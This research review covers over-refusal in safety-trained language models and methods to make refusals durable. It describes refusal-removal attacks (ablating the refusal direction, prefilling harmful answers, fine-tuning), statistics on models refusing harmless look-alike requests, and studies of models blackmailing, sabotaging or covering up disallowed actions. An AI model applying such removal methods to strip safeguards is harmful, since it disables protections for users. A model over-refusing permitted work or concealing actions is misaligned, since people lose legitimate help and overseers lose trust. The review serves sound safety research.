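Training a model on helpful answers to look-alikes, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, may not be enough to stop it from refusing them. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. In Llama 2 7B, the training updates from different harmful requests pointed in similar directions, probably because the refusals were so repetitive. The updates from look-alikes were more scattered, since each has its own helpful answer. Ten updates of length 1 in the same direction add up to a change of length 10, whereas ten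 in unrelated directions add up to only about 3.2, the square root of 10. The push toward refusal can therefore be stronger even if every look-alike in the data has the right answer.

Chen and his co-authors also plotted the activations and found that harmful requests and harmless look-alikes were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. Maskey, by contrast, found that refused harmless requests stay close to others of the same task. The findings may differ because the two teams studied different requests. A model may represent a harmless question that sounds dangerous much as it represents dangerous questions, but still represent a translation task containing a dangerous sentence as a translation task. If so, a single remedy is unlikely to work for both.

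### How much over-refusal can training remove?

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove many refusals of harmless requests. Chen's team trained Llama 2 7B's chat model on 500 examples: 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests, and 100 harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers. The share of hard OR-Bench requests the model answered rose from 26 to 66 percent, and the share on OKTest rose from 76 to 92 percent, though none of the training examples came from OKTest. Its safety score stayed at 96 percent on one test and fell from 99.8 to 97.9 percent on another.

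In this model, most of the over-refusal was easy to remove, and removing it reduced safety only slightly. But the same method does not always work. It reduced the share of hard OR-Bench requests that Gemma 7B answered from 62 to 58 percent.

Chen and his team improved on it by removing the part of each look-alike update that lay along the main directions of the harmful updates. In the two-weight example, this turns (2, 2) into (−0.4, 1.2), which is at right angles to (3, 1). An update in that direction lowers the log-odds of refusing the look-alike by only 0.16 instead of 0.8, but it doesn't change the log-odds of refusing the harmful request. In this example, over-refusal can therefore be removed without any loss of safety, but doing so takes five times as many updates.

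Chen and colleagues combined this with contrastive training, which pushes the activations of harmful requests away from those of harmless requests that resemble them. Llama 2 7B then answered 77 percent of the hard OR-Bench requests and Gemma 7B answered 70 percent, with safety scores at least as high as after ordinary fine-tuning. They tested only Llama 2 and Gemma 7B models, which are now old.

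Lu's team had used contrastive training before safety training instead of during it. They trained the lower layers to represent 250 look-alikes from XSTest differently from 500 harmful requests, then gave the model ordinary safety training. For comparison, they added the same look-alikes to ordinary safety training. The table shows the percentage of OR-Bench requests that each model answered.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | With look-alikes added | Contrastive training first |
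|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72 | 69 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 | 53 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 | 59 | 85 |

Safety changed by no more than 2 percentage points in the two larger models and improved in the smallest. The method lowered Llama's score on one general knowledge test from 45 to 39 percent. Still, separating the requests in advance clearly did more than adding the right answers to the data. This supports the gradient explanation, and Lu and colleagues confirmed that contrastive training reduced the gradient similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes.

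Matching the helpful examples to the triggers may also reduce refusals of harmless requests. When Xue's team retrained the Llama 3 model with about 22,000 ordinary instructions as its harmless data, the model refused 99.9 percent of the hard OR-Bench requests. With just 248 helpful answers to trigger-like requests, it refused 59 percent. It also became slightly less safe, as the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent on one test.

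However, the ordinary instructions were an unusually weak competitor. The model trained with them refused 96 percent of grade-school math problems, which suggests something had gone badly wrong. Lu's models, trained on a similar mixture, remained far more willing to answer.

Reinforcement learning is another approach for models that reason in writing. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that the reasoning of current models is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model would have made anyway. To make a model work out what a request meant before deciding whether to refuse, they trained one with 1.5 billion weights using separate rewards for its reasoning and its final answer. On harmful requests, one reward encouraged the model to take the dangerous interpretation seriously in its reasoning, and the other encouraged a safe final answer.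 On harmless requests, they rewarded the model for being helpful.

Its combined score for safety and compliance was 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained with a single reward for the answer. The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared scores, which favors uneven results. A model that refused everything would score 1 for safety and 0 for compliance, and its combined score would be 0.71, slightly higher than that of a model that scored 0.7 on both. The improvement is encouraging, but we can't tell from the combined score how much of it came from less over-refusal.

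### Does over-refusal come back with safety training?

Even if a developer selectively removes over-refusal, the next round of safety training might bring it back. This problem is separate from the difficulty of removing it.

Xue's experiments come closest to testing this, because the models had already lost their refusals. After renewed safety training, refusal of the hard OR-Bench requests rose from 17 percent to between 57 and 99.9 percent in the Llama 3 model, depending on the method and data. In a similarly treated Qwen2.5 model, it rose from 10 percent to 52 or 99.6 percent. Even the training designed to prevent over-refusal brought much of it back.

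But over-refusal does not return after every kind of safety training. Lu's models went through a contrastive stage first and kept much of its benefit through the later safety training. Chen's fine-tuning of Llama 2 included 200 refusals of harmful requests and still reduced over-refusal. The claim that over-refusal returns holds best for the simplest safety training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests and sees few helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble them.

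The return of over-refusal doesn't show that any of it survived the removal. Lu's base models had never been through safety training, and they developed over-refusal the first time they were. Xue and colleagues' result could likewise be new learning from the same sort of data. Testing whether over-refusal survived or was learned anew would require the same control as a test of relearning, a comparable model that had never learned to refuse.

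### Generalization of fear

Animals also become cautious about things that never hurt them. A dog that has learned to fear one tone will usually show some fear of similar tones, and less fear the more they differ from the original. Psychologists call this generalization. If the experimenter pairs the original tone with shock again, fear of the similar tones can return too, even though shock has never followed them.

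Over-refusal resembles this in several ways. Refusal of Xue's triggers faded as their wording moved away from the harmful examples, much as fear fades with distance from the original tone. It also returned when training on the harmful requests resumed. Developers can reduce over-refusal by mixing harmful requests with harmless look-alikes paired with helpful answers, just as experimenters can narrow an animal's fear by alternating the dangerous tone with a similar tone that isn't followed by a shock.

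The dog's avoidance and the model's over-refusal are less alike in their causes. The dog was not hearing the neighboring tone when it was shocked, but the words "Can you help me" were part of the harmful request, which makes them more like the box in which the dog was shocked. "Thank you for asking!" fits the comparison even less well. It caused over-refusal without any penalty and without the wording of a refusal, so over-refusal that spreads this way need not resemble fear.

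An animal that avoids something it mistakenly fears has little chance to learn that it is safe. Refusal doesn't prevent correction in this way when a model learns by imitation, because developers can train the model on the right answer even to requests it would have refused. If it still over-refuses after that training, the more likely cause is interference from similar harmful requests.

Xue's team also retrained the Llama 3 model with reinforcement learning, using a rule that scored whether its answers were harmful. When the harmless data were ordinary instructions, the model refused 98 percent of the hard OR-Bench requests, about as many as after imitation. But it refused only 7 percent of everyday requests, compared with 57 percent after imitation, and none of the mathematics problems. Refusal learned this way spread to requests that looked dangerous and hardly any further, which is closer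 to how fear generalizes in animals. But this method also penalizes the model for straying far from its starting behavior, which may be why it still answered most ordinary requests.

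## Can refusal be trained to last?

Most of the models that lost their refusals easily had learned them from short, repetitive answers that open with an apology or "I cannot". The refusals may have been easy to remove because they were taught this way, not because refusal itself is fragile. Several teams have tried to make refusals harder to remove, and their results help separate these two explanations.

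### Refusing without the refusal direction

Directional ablation works because so much of refusal depends on one component of the activations. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on refusals while erasing that component at randomly chosen layers and tokens, covering a quarter of all layer-token pairs on average. They calculated the refusal direction, which defines the component, once from the original model. Some of the training answers began with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text before turning into a refusal.

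To see why this could work, suppose the refusal direction adds 6 to the log-odds of refusing and the rest of the network adds −1 (these numbers are made up). The total is 5, so the model refuses 99.3 percent of the time. Training on a demonstration of refusal pushes the log-odds up with a strength of one minus the probability of refusing. That is only 0.007, so ordinary training teaches the rest of the network almost nothing. With the direction erased, the log-odds are −1 and the model refuses 27 percent of the time. The push is then 0.73, more than 100 times as strong, and it has to act through the rest of the network.

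To test the result, the researchers calculated a new refusal direction for each model, removed it, and gave the model 500 harmful requests. With its direction removed, the original Llama 3 8B chat model gave harmful answers to 92.5 percent of them. A version given ordinary refusal training on the same data did so for 83.5 percent, and the version trained with the direction partly missing did so for 0.2 percent. In Gemma 7B, the share fell from 78.9 percent to zero.

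The method worked less well in Llama 2 7B, where it reduced the share of requests answered harmfully from 90.4 to 36.9 percent. Removing the original model's refusal direction instead had no effect on the trained version, so its refusals had probably moved partly to a new direction rather than spreading out.

The increase in over-refusal depended on how often the researchers erased the direction during training. They selected each layer with probability p, then selected each token within a chosen layer with the same probability. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B from a separate series of runs, with over-refusal measured on 200 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

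| p | Harmful answers after removal of the direction | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Almost all of the protection appeared between 0.3 and 0.5, where over-refusal rose by only 5 points. Erasing the direction more often added little protection but much more over-refusal. One possible reason is that the direction helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so a model that has to refuse without it relies on cruder cues.

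In other models, the method's effect on over-refusal varied. Compared with ordinary refusal training on the same data, it led to less over-refusal in Llama 2 (21.5 versus 51.0 percent) and Mistral 7B (8.5 versus 33.0 percent), but more in Gemma (30.5 versus 20.0 percent). All the training data included 500 examples meant to limit over-refusal, and Xie and colleagues think better examples would reduce it further.

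### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained models to give longer refusals. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals are easy to find and remove because they leave a concentrated trace in the activations. They had GPT-4o write answers to 4,289 harmful requests, each giving a neutral overview of the topic, then explicitly refusing, then explaining the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three chat models on these answers and 5,711 ordinary ones, and tested them on 550 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused before and after the researchers removed its refusal direction.

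| Model | Original: before and after | Longer refusals: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 and 20.7 | 100.0 and 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 and 15.1 | 100.0 and 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 and 13.6 | 100.0 and 96.7 |

The difference is large, but the comparison lacks a model trained on the same harmful requests with short refusals, so some of the benefit could come from the extra training rather than the longer answers. Xie and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training on their data gave Llama 3 little protection, which makes the extra training less likely to be the whole explanation.

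The scoring may also overstate how well the method works. The judge classified responses as safe or unsafe, so a model that gave a harmless overview of the topic and never went on to refuse could still count as having refused, although its answer would be closer to deflection.

Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the durability to the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Removing the refusal direction shrank this distance by 38 percent in the original Qwen 1.5B and by only 13 percent in the version with longer refusals. But the explanation does not fit Llama 2. After the removal, the original Llama 2 still had a larger distance than the version with longer refusals (83 versus 61), yet it refused far fewer harmful questions.

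Training models to give longer refusals lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Removing the refusal direction then did more damage than it had in the original models. Llama 2's knowledge score fell by another 4.6 points, and about a tenth of its answers became incoherent. Refusal had apparently become more entangled with the model's other abilities, which is a reasonable sign that it was less superficial.

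The researchers' four main measures did not include over-refusal. *Addition by Subtraction*, a November 2026 paper about another way of spreading safety across a model, found that refusals of harmless requests rose slightly in Gemma 2 2B and stayed the same or fell in the other models. Together with the mixed results from Xie and colleagues, this suggests that making refusal durable need not increase over-refusal much.

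### Stopping partway through an answer

A refusal that depends on the first few tokens fails once a harmful answer is under way, but it can often be restored. In a chat model's input, a short marker separates the user's request from the model's answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that inserting this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, as though it were starting its reply afresh.

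Their system does this at regular intervals. In one version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the marker, and the system stops the answer if those tokens contain a refusal. In the other, a small classifier uses the activations at the marker to predict whether the answer is harmful. Neither version changes the model's weights.

To test the system, the researchers gave Gemma 2 9B harmful answers that were already 500 tokens long. On its own, the model almost always continued them, refusing at most 1.3 percent of the time on any of four sets of requests. With the first version, it refused 79 to 94 percent of the time, and the classifier stopped at least 99.7 percent of the answers.

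Of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the first version wrongly flagged 6.2 percent and the classifier 0.4 percent. Gemma refused 14 percent of these prompts without any added check. The first two figures cover only what the checks flagged, so they do not mean that the system fixed Gemma's existing over-refusal.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a trained alternative, which Qi and colleagues had proposed in 2024. It fine-tunes models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. A Gemma model trained this way refused about 90 percent of the time after 100 harmful tokens and 47 to 61 percent after 500. Fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions for 50 updates reduced the 100-token rate to 10 percent. The classifier still stopped more than 99 percent of harmful answers after 1,000 such updates.

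The drop from 90 to 10 percent matters for the comparison with avoidance because it happened during harmless training that was not meant to remove refusal. This refusal was deeper in that it appeared later in an answer, but it survived new learning no better. The classifier survived, but it relies on the model's ability to recognize harm rather than on learned refusal.

### Penalties in the middle of an answer

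Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, came closer to punishment than any of these teams. Their reinforcement learning starts the model partway into a harmful answer and lets it continue or turn back. A separate probe measures the harmful content, and the penalty grows as it accumulates. The penalty therefore reaches the later parts of a harmful answer, which ordinary training seldom does. The model's position is like that of a dog that starts on the shock floor and gets more shocks the longer it stays.

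Supplying a harmful opening to Llama 2 7B's answer produced harmful content 27.1 percent of the time before this training and zero percent afterwards. The rate was also zero for Llama 3.1 8B after the training, compared with 51.2 percent for a version that had learned safety by imitation.

But penalties were probably not essential. Xie and colleagues included harmful openings in their imitation data. Even without erasing the refusal direction, this reduced the success of a similar attack on Llama 3 8B from 86.8 to 3.0 percent. The two teams' tests differ, so the small gap between 3.0 percent and zero means little. Both kinds of training gave the model practice at refusing after it had begun a harmful answer. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison also concerns attacks through the wording of a request or answer, not later training, so it cannot show whether penalties make refusal last after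 the penalties stop.

### Different training, different refusals

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three base models in three ways: by imitating answers, by imitating answers preceded by reasons for the safety decision, and by preference optimization. The first percentage in each cell is the share of 420 harmful requests, many of them disguised, that the model answered unsafely. The second is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that it refused.

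| Model | Answers alone | Reasons and answers | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3 and 59.6 | 6.7 and 42.8 | 1.2 and 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0 and 36.0 | 7.9 and 0.8 | 0.0 and 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.4 and 62.4 | 4.3 and 24.0 | 3.8 and 32.0 |

In all three models, adding reasons reduced both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless prompts. The best result was in Gemma, which refused almost none of the harmless prompts after training on reasons. Preference training gave the fewest unsafe answers, though in Qwen its lead over training on reasons was too small to mean much. It also used a different set of examples, which may explain part of its advantage.

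The training also changed refusal inside the models. Imitation and preference training produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by training on reasons. In Llama and Qwen, the signal along the refusal direction peaked in the middle layers after imitation or preference training, but rose gradually through the network after training on reasons.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method achieved all three of their aims: refusal that does not depend on a few components, safety without a loss of ability, and behavior that developers can correct with small edits. The first and third aims are in tension, because training that prevents small edits from removing correct refusals may also prevent them from removing mistaken ones.

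Developers also change their training between releases, but newer models are not reliably more resistant to refusal removal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared five pairs of older and newer models. After direction-based removal, the newer model in each pair kept anywhere from 1 percentage point less refusal than the older one to 37 points more.

### Reasons and character

Training on reasons can also change how a model behaves in situations far from its training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic study of fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did not misbehave reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethical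 obligations, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These conversations were much less like the test, but training on them matched the earlier approach's lowest misconduct rate, about 1 percent, with a twenty-eighth as much data. A model had first rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, so conversations about ethical dilemmas were not enough by themselves.

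The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging. But that training also rewarded harmless behavior, so it was not like disconnecting the dog's shock. The experiment also measured misconduct rather than refusal, so a model could do well on it and still refuse too much or too little.

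Documents of this kind can change the effect of later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had received. An experiment that covers only the final stage of training could therefore miss part of what makes a disposition last.

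Some of the evidence from Anthropic is unfavorable. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas similar to the test reduced misconduct on the test but not on separate audits. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had engaged in notable unwanted behavior, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Some kinds of training generalize much better than others, but developers cannot yet count on training to generalize.

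### Recipes, penalties and special effort

The easy removal of refusals mainly reflects how models were trained, because durability varies so much with training. Xie and colleagues trained the same chat model on the same examples in different ways. When they removed the refusal direction, refusals mostly vanished or almost entirely survived, depending on the training method. Nothing about refusal itself can explain that difference, so the ease of removing these refusals does not show that refusal is shallow by nature.

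Most of the durable refusals came from imitation, in which the model is not penalized for its own behavior. They show that a network can learn to refuse more robustly, but they do not support the idea that punishment leaves lasting caution. The animal evidence does not provide a simple law about punishment that could be applied to models either.

However, someone who doubts the comparison can fairly object that these results took special effort, which suggests that training a model to refuse does not naturally produce lasting caution. Solomon's dogs kept jumping although nobody had designed their training to make the habit resist removal. To get something comparable in a model, researchers had to erase parts of its activations during training or write thousands of long refusals.

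This reply is mostly right about ordinary safety training. We can conclude less from it about penalties, which may play only a small part in that training. The special effort also had a harder goal, which was to make refusals survive directional ablation. The dogs' avoidance only had to continue after the shocks stopped, and it was never put through a comparable test.

A defense that passes one test may also fail another. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in which defenses designed to withstand fine-tuning gave little protection against removal of the refusal direction. The removal succeeded 79 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent without a defense. Xie and colleagues designed their method to withstand removal of the refusal direction and did not study fine-tuning attacks. Harmless fine-tuning would be the more revealing test of their models.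 If the refusals faded as fast as those of the Gemma model that had learned to turn back partway, the training would have made them hard to remove but not persistent.
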